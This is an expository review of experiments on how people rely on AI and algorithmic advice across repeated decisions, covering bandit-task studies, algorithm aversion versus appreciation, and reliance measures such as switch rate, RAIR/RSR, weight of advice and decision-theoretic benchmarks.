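# Experiments on How People Rely on AI Advice over Repeated Decisions

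## What these experiments study and how they are built

Experiments on reliance on AI advice study what people do when a computer recommends a choice that they are free to ignore. The recommendation may come from a simple statistical formula or from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Many of these experiments ask each person for a single decision, but others ask for a long series of decisions with the same adviser, so that what happens in one round can change what the person does in the next.

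One round of the experiment in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates most of the basic ideas. In the study, 52 online workers played a game with six slot machines. Each machine paid between 0 and 4 points per play, with fixed odds that the player did not know. The player first picked a machine. An algorithm, which the instructions called a "robot", then highlighted the machine it would have picked. The player could switch or stay, then played one machine and collected its payoff. The game lasted thirty rounds.

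Researchers define reliance as acting on advice because an adviser gave it. If a player picks the second slot machine, sees the fifth recommended, and then plays the fifth, the advice almost certainly changed her choice. If she had picked the fifth to begin with, her final choice would still match the advice, but the advice would have changed nothing. The agreement rate, or match rate, is the share of choices that match the advice. It is only a rough measure of the advice's influence, which is the change the advice causes. Overreliance is following advice that should have been rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice that should have been followed. With slot machines, it is hard to tell which advice should have been followed, because a sound recommendation can pay nothing on a given play.

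Researchers call this kind of game a bandit task, after the old nickname for slot machines, and they call the options "arms". The player chooses again and again among options with unknown average payoffs, and usually sees the payoff only of the option she chose. That creates a dilemma. Trying a neglected machine brings information (exploration), while playing the machine that looks best so far brings points (exploitation), and one pull can rarely do both jobs well. To score a player, experimenters compute her regret, the reward she lost by not playing the best machine every time:

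$$\text{regret}(n) = \mu^{*} n - \sum_{j=1}^{K} T_j(n), \qquad \mu^{*} = \max_{1 \le i \le K} \mu_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of machines, $n$ the number of rounds, $\mu_i$ the average payoff of machine $i$, and $T_j(n)$ the total the player has collected from machine $j$. If the best machine pays 2.5 points on average, thirty plays of it should bring 75 points, so a player who collects 55 has a regret of 20. Only the experimenter, who set the odds, can calculate regret. Because the formula counts points actually collected, luck makes a single player's regret a noisy measure, so researchers average over many players.

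### What repetition adds

Earlier research on algorithmic advice had mostly studied one-off decisions and had produced conflicting results, according to Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*. In their experiment, about 600 people did a bandit task, choosing repeatedly among ten options.

The most obvious thing a series of decisions can add is outcome feedback, meaning information after a decision on how it turned out or whether the advice was right. Feedback helps people get better at the task even without an adviser, so a player who does well in round thirty may owe it to practice. Bao and colleagues dealt with this by having everyone play without help first, then giving three groups an algorithm's advice while a fourth group carried on alone, so that any gains in the fourth group came from practice.

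People also learn about the adviser. In one-shot studies, the experimenter typically tells participants how often the algorithm has been right, but over a series of decisions they can find out for themselves. Bao and colleagues point out that, because the payoff comes from the option the player chose, someone who distrusts the algorithm at the start and ignores it gets fewer chances to see how good its suggestions were. Early distrust can therefore last simply because that person never collected the evidence against it.

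Advice can also have a delayed effect. In the slot-machine game, Pandya and colleagues found that players seldom switched to the highlighted machine immediately, but that the suggestions changed which machines they picked in later rounds. By round twelve, eleven earlier suggestions may have shaped the pick a player makes before seeing that round's advice, so only a separate group without any advice can show what players would have done alone. Some experimenters end with a post-advice phase, in which the adviser is removed, to see whether people have learned something from the adviser or have lost the habit of working the problem out.

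### Two meanings of "sequential"

The word "sequential" has two meanings in this research. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, it describes the task. In that 2025 study, 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires, in which each action affects what comes next. The study's AI system is a borderline case of advice, because it narrows the set of permitted actions and the player must choose from that set. In much of the literature on AI-assisted judgement, however, a "sequential paradigm" refers to the order of events within a single decision: the person commits to an answer, sees the advice, and then may revise. A study can be sequential in that sense even if each person answers only one question.

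In an answer-first design, people answer before they see the AI's advice. This name distinguishes the design from "sequential decisions," a series of choices in which earlier choices or outcomes can inform or change later ones. The slot-machine game is answer-first and also involves sequential decisions. A concurrent design shows the advice together with the problem, so it records no unaided choice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses data from both designs. It could count how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in the answer-first data, but for the concurrent data it had to infer switching by comparing people who got advice with a control group who got none.

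Concurrent advice is closer to how many tools work, since few programs wait for the user to commit to an answer. The answer-first design gives cleaner data but can introduce oddities into the task. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) asked 462 working adults to judge six times which of two populations was larger, and the AI always recommended the answer the participant had not chosen. This guaranteed disagreement, but it also meant that the AI was wrong exactly when the participant was right, so participants who were better at the task received worse advice.

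### From human advisers to algorithms

The answer-first design is older than AI advice. In 1995 Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced the judge-adviser system, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate, and gives a final one. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), the main finding of the work that followed is that people give advice too little weight. Someone who gets an estimate from one randomly chosen peer should on average move about halfway towards it, because two people's errors partly cancel out, but people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way.

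A separate line of research studied how people use machines. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways human operators go wrong with automated equipment. They used "misuse" for overreliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring, and "disuse" for neglecting equipment that would have helped. They argued that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which makes it a result of repeated experience, since operators learn over time to ignore an alarm.

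The third line of work began with a comparison between experts and formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and reported that statistical methods outperformed human judges. Clinicians reacted badly to this finding. For decades afterwards, the belief that people resist algorithms rested largely on anecdotes about such reactions, and it was widely accepted before many people had tested it.

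*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known test. In its five studies, people forecast real outcomes, and a statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Most of the studies asked either how well business students had done, judging from their applications, or how US states ranked by airline passengers. In the basic version, all participants except a control group first went through 15 practice cases. Some saw how the model did, some saw how they themselves did, and some saw both. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus on the next ten cases.

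Human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the forecasts about students, and 90 to 97% larger in those about airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both the human and the model forecasts had seen the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Watching humans make larger errors did not reliably lower confidence in humans. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

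The result is solid, though a little less uniform than its reputation suggests. In the first airline study, the drop was no longer statistically significant among participants who had themselves seen the model perform better (p = .11). It was significant in a larger repeat with 1,036 people, which Dietvorst and colleagues ran partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Participants also had to use the model for every case or none, so someone willing to follow it on seven cases out of ten could not show that. The experiments therefore measure willingness to hand over the whole job, which is a harsher test than taking advice case by case.

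Four years later Logg and colleagues reported the opposite pattern and named it algorithm appreciation. They used the judge-adviser method, giving everyone the same advice and changing only its label. In one experiment 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and were then told that either an algorithm or a group of earlier participants had estimated it at 163 pounds (the true figure was 164). People moved their guesses 45% of the way to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The gap also appeared in forecasts of song rankings (37% versus 21%) and of romantic attraction (38% versus 26%). When the team asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the attraction result, the average prediction was that people would rely more on advice from other people.

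### Why the question became "when?"

The two papers contradict each other much less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, others often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, which it never claimed. Its own control groups, who had not yet seen the model err, either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Logg's participants likewise had no information about past performance. The studies also compared the algorithm with different alternatives. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of people preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own, so some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is probably attachment to one's own opinion. Experience also matters, as 70 national security professionals discounted advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

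For repeated decisions, the important difference between Logg's and Dietvorst's experiments is timing. A person starting a series of decisions has a label and some expectations, like Logg's participants. After several rounds of feedback, she has seen the algorithm make errors, like Dietvorst's participants. The same person could show appreciation in round one and aversion in round ten, and a study that averaged over the rounds might find neither.

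Both terms describe how much people rely on one source compared with another, not whether they rely on it as much as they should. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314 people. Participants moved 34% of the way towards its figure, compared with 24% when the advice came from a single person. They showed appreciation but still relied on the algorithm far too little, since their own guess added almost nothing to 314 others.

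Later reviews looked for the conditions under which people prefer AI to humans, or the reverse. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment (by 0.27 standard deviations), and prefer humans otherwise (by 0.50). For example, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people prefer AI for sorting large data sets and humans for therapy and job interviews. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covered 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which approached zero in the most recent studies and was smaller in more realistic ones. The two reviews disagree about robots. Qin, Lu and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots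 than for disembodied algorithms, while the other review found that robots drew the most negative responses of all.

Stated preference is a poor guide to behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026), participants made a single decision about how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to donate to a malaria charity, after discussing it with ChatGPT, with another person, or with nobody. They preferred the AI as an adviser, but their donations came out the same. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) instead has each participant make forecasts over 32 rounds, with advice from an "enterprise" AI, a "personal" AI and a human expert. It estimates reliance by comparing participants' forecasts before and after the advice. The human expert advises in only two rounds, which leaves little data for comparing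 the expert with the AIs.

### The designs

Laboratory work on repeated decisions uses four main designs. In bandit tasks, people look for the best of several options while an algorithm suggests which to try. In reliability-learning tasks, the experimenter controls how often the advice is right and observes whether people adjust their reliance to match. In sequential games, such as the wildfire game, each move changes the situation the player faces next. In series of separate judgements, people work through unconnected cases, so they can carry over only what they have learned about the task or the adviser.

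Outside the laboratory, researchers use field experiments that randomly assign advice to people making real decisions, workplace records of what staff did with advice from their employer's system, and surveys of how much people use such advice and what they think of it. They have seldom combined laboratory work with these methods. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues reviewed 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and found two distinct streams, with behavioural researchers running experiments in laboratories and organisational researchers observing advice in the field.

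## How reliance is measured

Suppose that a person choosing alone picks what an adviser would have suggested on 70% of trials, and that with the advice in front of her she picks it on 80%. Her agreement with the advice is 80%, which sounds like heavy reliance, but the advice's influence is only 10 percentage points. The advice could win her over only on the 30% of trials where she would otherwise have disagreed. If she never dropped a choice that already agreed with it, the advice turned a third of those would-be disagreements:

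$$\frac{80 - 70}{100 - 70} = \frac{1}{3}$$

That condition matters because some people back away from a choice when a machine suggests it. If the advice put her off 5 choices in every hundred that she would otherwise have made, she must have switched to the advised choice in 15 of the 30 disagreements, or half, to reach the same 80%. The 10 points are a net effect and could hide many switches in both directions.

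The calculation depends on the 70% figure, which experimenters can't observe if they record only choices made with advice. Some common measures don't need this figure, and others require a special experimental design to obtain it.

### Match rate and switch rate

The match rate needs nothing but a log of advice and choices:

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{\text{decisions where the final choice equals the advice}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

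The agreement rate can overstate reliance because two competent parties often agree simply by both being right. If a person and an AI each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly and make their errors independently, they will agree on 82% of questions without communicating.

Many researchers split the match rate by the quality of the advice, counting how often people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this still doesn't separate reliance on the advice from decisions people would have made without it. For example, a doctor who would have made the right diagnosis alone gets credit for relying well on a correct AI. The researchers also see an ethical difference between a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because of the AI's advice and one who would have made it anyway, but the split match rate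 counts them the same way.

The usual remedy is to record the person's own answer first and look only at the cases where it differs from the advice:

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the first answer differed and the final one equals the advice}}{\text{cases where the first answer differed from the advice}}$$

Measures of reliance exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agree because, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), reliance can't be inferred from them. This leaves less data. In one analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants produced 206 usable disagreements, fewer than eight each on average. Disagreements are also an unusual sample, since on a yes/no question either the person or the AI must be wrong. And advice that confirms an answer may still have an effect, for instance by stopping someone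 from changing a correct answer.

### Good switches and bad switches

Schemmer and colleagues divide the disagreements according to who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of correct advice that people adopt when their own answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct answers that people keep when the advice was wrong:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

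$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Someone who always adopts the AI's advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always keeps their own answer scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

*Beyond AI advice* reports both shares for ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on topics from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. People adopted correct advice in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and they kept a correct answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. A single switch rate would have combined these results into about 29%. The 80% mostly reflects reluctance to switch rather than good judgement, since people also kept about two-thirds of their wrong answers.

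To separate reluctance from judgement, the same study borrows signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. Here the hit rate $HR$ is the rate at which people accept correct advice they disagreed with, and the false alarm rate $FAR$ is the rate at which they accept wrong advice:

$$d' = z(HR) - z(FAR), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(HR) + z(FAR)\right]$$

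The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A $d'$ of zero means that people accept good and bad advice equally often, and a positive $c$ means that they lean towards rejecting advice regardless of quality. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, so people in these datasets had a slight ability to tell good advice from bad and a marked tendency to reject both.

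All these measures depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Someone who follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten is counted as overrelying in the tenth case, even though she had no way of knowing that the advice was wrong.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way. Weight of advice (WOA) is the fraction of the distance they cover:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

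Weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 10/20, or 0.5. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) inferred the weight people gave advice from their first and final estimates. Logg and colleagues cite a typical movement of 30 to 35%, which is a weight of 0.3 to 0.35. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the common range slightly lower, at 0.2 to 0.3.

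The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and it can give extreme weights when the two are close. Someone who says 40, hears 41 and ends on 43 has a weight of 3, which is not a useful measure of reliance. Averages also don't show how people differ. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move 30% of the way to the advice, or from three who adopt it fully and seven who ignore it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore use a two-stage model. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, each with some probability, and only those who compromise then choose a weight between 0 and 1.

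Earlier studies agreed that people give advice less weight the farther it is from their own estimate, but *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* argues that those studies' designs could not properly test for a steady decline. The same paper points out that people may make some use even of advice to which they give zero weight. For example, someone who estimates 40, is advised 42 and stays at 40 may well feel surer of her answer. The effect of distance also makes trends over a long series of decisions hard to interpret. As people get better at a task, their first estimates move closer to a good adviser's, so their average weight of advice may change while their opinion of the adviser stays the same.

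### Four ways to find the missing baseline

In an answer-first design, participants answer before they see the AI's advice, so researchers have a baseline for every person on every case and can see clearly who changed their answer and when. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used a procedure that is now typical. Their 348 participants read a profile, made a prediction about the person, such as whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and had to identify the features it highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they gave a second prediction and confidence rating.

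For the datasets in which advised participants never gave a first answer, *Beyond AI advice* compares them with a control group that received no advice. For each case, it applies the calculation from the start of this section, dividing the actual change (the gap between the two groups' answers) by the potential change (the share of control participants who disagreed with the AI) to get the acceptance rate. The rate is noisy when few people judge each case (in the hotel-review data, each review had five unaided answers). The study sets the rate to zero when the control group agreed unanimously with the AI, when advised people moved away from the advice, and when the ratio came out above 1. These rules keep the rate between 0 and 1 but distort the average. Unanimous cases count as rejected advice although there was nobody to persuade, and cases where people moved away from the advice count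 as zero instead of as negative values.

Experimenters can also have the same people work both with and without advice. In one of the medical datasets, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips alone and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed them again with the AI's help. This removes differences between groups, but the first session only roughly shows what a doctor would have said unaided in the second. Doctors do not always give the same answer twice, so some of the apparent switches to the AI's answer might have happened without it. Effects of practice and fatigue can also be mistaken for effects of the advice. An unaided phase after the advice makes a poor baseline, because the advice may still affect people's choices.

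The easiest method is to simulate the advice. Researchers take choices that people made alone, run the algorithm on the same cases, and count how often the two match. This gives a figure like the 70%, even from records that predate the adviser. The control-group method does the same when it scores unaided people against recommendations they never saw. But old records come from other people and other cases, so the comparison is reliable only if they resemble the advised group and its cases. In a bandit task, the algorithm's suggestion depends on the payoffs so far, so researchers must rerun it on each unaided player's own history. After the first few rounds, advised and unaided players have seen different payoffs, so their match rates no longer describe the same decisions.

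### What answering first may change

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's may change how much they rely on it. Some researchers favour this answer-first design for that reason, arguing that people who must decide alone think harder and bring more to mind. But stating an answer could also make people surer of it, which would lower the reliance being measured. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

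Direct comparisons of the two designs suggest that they lead to similar accuracy. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) had laypeople predict whether offenders would be arrested again, and found no sign that those who saw the algorithm's prediction straight away anchored on it. Accuracy was also similar in an image-classification study that used both designs. But people may still rely on the advice more in one design than in the other, because the gains from following more good advice can be offset by the losses from following more bad advice.

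As the slot-machine game showed, people's first answers may already reflect advice from earlier rounds. If those answers move closer to the adviser's, a person's switch rate could fall while the adviser's total influence grows. First answers still show when and how people change their minds, but measuring the total influence requires a control group.

### Inferring reliance when nobody answers first

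In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model to estimate reliance from concurrent designs, in which people see the advice alongside the problem. The model assumes that a person privately forms an answer, keeps it if it matches the advice, and otherwise switches to the advice with some probability $\alpha$. The researcher sees only the final choices and has to infer $\alpha$ from them.

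This requires an estimate of what the person would have answered alone. Tejeda and colleagues get it from trials without advice, using a method from educational testing called item-response theory. The chance $\theta$ that person $i$ classifies image $j$ correctly without help depends on the person's ability $a_i$, the image's difficulty $d_j$, and $s_j$, which measures how sharply the image separates able people from less able ones:

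$$\log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}} = s_j a_i - d_j$$

When the AI's advice is correct, a person can end up with the right answer in two ways. She knew it already, or she was wrong and switched:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{advice correct}) = \theta + (1-\theta)\,\alpha$$

Solving for $\alpha$ gives $(P-\theta)/(1-\theta)$. With $\theta$ at 70% and $P$ at 80%, $\alpha$ is one third, as in the opening example. The model adds a separate $\theta$ for every person and image, and a switching probability that varies with the person's confidence (three levels), the AI's displayed confidence (four levels) and the quality of the AI (three versions). When the advice is on screen, the model must also estimate the person's confidence in their private answer.

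To validate the model, the team ran two experiments in which people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog" and "truck". Each participant worked with one of three AI classifiers, one worse than an average person, one about as good, and one better. Nobody told the participants which classifier they had, but they saw the correct answer after every trial.

In the concurrent experiment, 60 people classified 256 images each, in four blocks of 48 trials with advice and then 16 without. In the answer-first experiment, 75 people classified 192 images each and could revise their answers after seeing the advice. Participants' accuracy with the worst, middle and best classifier was 57%, 62% and 68% in the concurrent experiment, and 56%, 61% and 65% in the answer-first experiment. Statistical tests gave no evidence of a difference between the two experiments.

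Tejeda and colleagues tested the model mainly by comparing the switching it inferred from the concurrent data with the switching they observed directly in the answer-first data. The patterns were similar, though the exact values differed. In both experiments, people took more advice when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when they had a better classifier. The average participant's switching policy ranked at the 97th, 87th and 92nd percentile for accuracy among all available policies with the worst, middle and best classifier, respectively. The team attributed this partly to the task, since nearly everyone is an expert at recognising everyday objects, and partly to the constant feedback.

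The model assumes that people form their own answer before they consider the advice, but they may not do this when the advice is already on screen. A person who copies the AI without looking at the picture and one who thinks hard and then defers would both get a high $\alpha$. The model also assumes that each person follows one fixed policy for the whole session, although participants started out knowing nothing about their classifier and must have learned how good it was along the way. Tejeda and colleagues leave trial-by-trial change to future work, and models of how people learn an adviser's accuracy address this.

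### How much reliance would have been right

A switch rate of one third might be far too low or far too high, depending on how good the adviser is and how well the person can spot its errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, supply a standard by asking what an ideal user would have earned with the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the AI's recommendation $y^{AI}$ differs from her own $y^{H}$:

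$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

In this framework, the ideal user sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, knows each answer's chance of being right given everything on view, and picks the one more likely to be right. In an invented example, a person and an AI answer 100 yes/no cases worth a point each. They agree on 60 and are right on 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40. In 20 of these, the visible details favour the AI, which is right 80% of the time. In the other 20, the details favour the person, and the AI is right only 40% of the time.

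| Who decides | Disagreements settled in the AI's favour | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0 of 40 | 66 |
| The AI alone (the baseline, $R_0$) | 40 of 40 | 74 |
| The ideal user (the benchmark, $R$) | the 20 that favour the AI | 78 |
| An ideal user obliged to follow the AI 30 times ($R^m$) | those 20, plus 10 others | 76 |
| An actual person who follows it 30 times, indiscriminately ($B$) | 15 of each kind | 72 |

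The baseline is the better of the two parties working alone, and the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 4 points, is the most that anyone could gain by combining them. Guo and colleagues express the losses as fractions of that gap:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0}$$

The actual person loses 2 points (0.5 of the gap) by following the AI too often and another 4 points (1.0 of the gap) by following it on the wrong cases. Her results also show why cruder analyses contradict one another. She does better with advice than alone but worse than the AI, which suggests that she should have followed it more, yet the ideal user follows it less often than she does.

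Measuring the loss in points also accounts for how much the reliance level matters. If the person and the AI are equally bad guessers, any level earns about the same, so a person far from the best level loses almost no points.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would barely have beaten the AI alone. The experiment therefore could not have shown much benefit from teamwork. Bansal and colleagues, who used law-school admission questions, suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it too much, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from people failing to tell which of the AI's recommendations were wrong. This suggests that people need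 help judging which answers to doubt, and that telling them how accurate the AI is overall will not do much.

The third was the rearrest study, which had found no clear difference between seeing the advice first and answering first. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making people answer first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on the advice.

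The benchmark is hard to estimate, though. When every case is unique, such as a hotel review, researchers cannot tell from the data how often the AI is right on similar cases. The main analyses treat the experiment's results as the full truth, so the ideal user in effect knows the answer to each case and the discrimination loss is at its largest. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which makes the ideal user less accurate, and report that their conclusions held. The framework covers only choices between two answers, so it does not fit estimates that people can average. The benchmark is also demanding for repeated decisions because the ideal user knows the AI's accuracy from the first trial, while a real person has to learn it, so some of the loss in early rounds reflects what people have not yet had a chance to learn.

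### What researchers use in practice

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments from 2020 to 2025 that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty used an answer-first design and four used a concurrent one; some used both. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR), nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR), eight reported the match rate, and eight reported the switch rate. The match rate is probably more common in the wider literature than in this sample, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

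These studies define "overreliance" differently. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, the AI also gives a wrong answer, and the person's final answer is wrong. Ten of the studies count this as overreliance, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, even though the advice may have had no effect. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and exclude the case. The remaining two, which examine whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or harmful, call it "detrimental reliance". Rates of overreliance from different papers are therefore often not comparable, and readers should check the denominators before comparing them. Readers should also check the formulas, because the review's appendix inverts the one for weight of advice, which would turn the 0.5 in the earlier example into 2, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024)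 gives the formulas for RAIR and RSR the same name.

Many of the studies also collected ratings of trust or confidence, but people can trust an AI highly without using it well. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies report a single reliance rate for the whole experiment and that few track how reliance changes over time. They also note that the output of generative AI often can't be judged against a single correct answer. RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated for a business plan or a draft letter, because both formulas require counting the cases in which the advice was right or wrong.

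## Bandit tasks with an algorithm as adviser

In a bandit task, the experimenter sets every payoff and so knows exactly how good each suggestion was. The experimenter also controls the adviser. An algorithm needs only a few lines of arithmetic to play slot machines well, and changing one number in that arithmetic can make it explore more without making its advice worse on average.

### How the adviser picks an arm

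Most of these advisers give each arm a score and recommend the arm with the highest. The score is the arm's estimated average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}_k = \hat{\mu}_k + \phi\,\hat{\sigma}_k$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the estimated mean of arm $k$, $\hat{\sigma}_k$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and the weight $\phi$ sets how much that uncertainty adds to the arm's score. Suppose arm A has an estimated mean of 58 and an uncertainty of 3, because the player has tried it many times. Arm B has an estimated mean of 54 and an uncertainty of 8, because she has barely tried it. With $\phi = 0.4$, A scores 59.2 and B scores 57.2, so the adviser suggests A. With $\phi = 3.3$, A scores 67.9 and B scores 80.4, so the adviser suggests B. The adviser switches from A to B when $\phi$ rises above 0.8.

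Suggesting B is reasonable because, on these figures, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that B is the better arm, and a player with sixty rounds left has enough time to find out. But B will probably give a smaller reward on the next pull, and the player sees only a highlighted arm, with no indication that the adviser picked it for the information it would provide.

Bao and colleagues computed the estimates with a learning rule called a Kalman filter, which moves an arm's estimate part of the way towards each new payoff and takes smaller steps as evidence accumulates. In their game, each arm is a box that starts with an estimated mean of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. If the first opening pays 70, the estimate moves halfway, to 60, and the uncertainty falls to about 7. The second opening moves the estimate a third of the way to the new payoff, and the third moves it a quarter. After ten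 openings the uncertainty is about 3.

Pandya and colleagues used a standard rule called the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It has the same two parts, but it computes the bonus from counts alone:

$$\bar{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{\mu}_i$ is the average payoff of machine $i$ so far, $n_i$ the number of times the player has played it, and $n$ the number of pulls in total. Take the twentieth pull of a thirty-pull game. A machine that has averaged 2.3 points over ten plays gets a bonus of 0.77 and scores 3.07. A machine that has averaged 1.6 over two plays gets a bonus of 1.73 and scores 3.33, so UCB recommends it. That is a lot of curiosity with ten pulls to go. The rule has a mathematical guarantee that its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, but such a guarantee is of little help in so short a game.

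Pandya and colleagues therefore wrote a "horizon-aware" version, which multiplies the bonus by a factor that falls linearly from 1 on the first pull to 0 on the last. At the twentieth pull the factor is about a third. The scores become 2.57 and 2.20, so the algorithm again recommends the machine with the better record.

They also used two cruder advisers, which recommend either the machine with the best average so far or a random one. The "0.1-greedy" adviser picks at random 10% of the time, which is too little exploration, and the "0.9-greedy" adviser does so 90% of the time, which is far too much.

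### Four advisers for the same players

All 52 players in Pandya and colleagues' study played alone and with each of the four advisers, in varying order, so each player's results could be compared across conditions. People playing alone had an average regret of 23 points. In simulations without a human, regret was 23 for UCB, 22 for the horizon-aware version, 36 for the 0.1-greedy adviser and 40 for the 0.9-greedy adviser.

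The ranking of the teams partly followed the ranking of the algorithms. Only the teams advised by the horizon-aware algorithm did better than people playing alone, and they also did better than that algorithm alone. UCB was one point worse than the horizon-aware algorithm when each played alone, but the teams it advised were 6 points worse. Pandya and colleagues call this 6-point gap significant, although the pairwise tests they spell out are all against the 0.9-greedy adviser. The 0.1-greedy algorithm was 13 points worse than UCB in solo play, but people did about equally well with either adviser (the 0.1-greedy teams were 2 points better, which is within the noise).

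People seldom took the advice immediately. They switched to the highlighted machine in about 4% of all rounds, counting those where they already agreed with the advice, or roughly once in a thirty-pull game. One changed pull per game can hardly explain gaps of 6 points, so Pandya and colleagues looked for a delayed effect.

They measured how many pulls people took to choose a machine after the adviser suggested it. For a baseline, they ran each algorithm over games that people had played alone and measured how long those players took to choose the machines it would have suggested. Without advice, people took 5.4 pulls on average to choose the horizon-aware algorithm's machines, compared with fewer than 2 when they saw its suggestions. For the 0.1-greedy algorithm, the delay was about 2.5 pulls with or without advice, because people already played much as it did.

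A shorter delay does not by itself prove that people followed the suggestion late, because anyone who finds the best machine sooner will also agree sooner with a competent adviser. Pandya and colleagues have stronger evidence. They graded the picks people made before seeing each round's advice against the horizon-aware rule, and the grades followed a different course over the game from those of unadvised players. Earlier suggestions had therefore changed how people played, even though almost nobody had visibly followed one.

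The evidence is much weaker for their third finding, that people do best with an adviser whose strategy resembles their own. Pandya and colleagues plotted how evenly each person spread their plays over the six machines during the game when playing without advice, then sorted the players into two groups by hand. The first group, of 21 people, tried everything and then settled on one or two machines, as the horizon-aware algorithm does. The other 31 kept exploring at a steady rate, so their curves resembled that of the 0.1-greedy algorithm. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the horizon-aware adviser, compared with 16% in the second. In the second group, 39% did best with the 0.1-greedy adviser, compared with 7% in the first.

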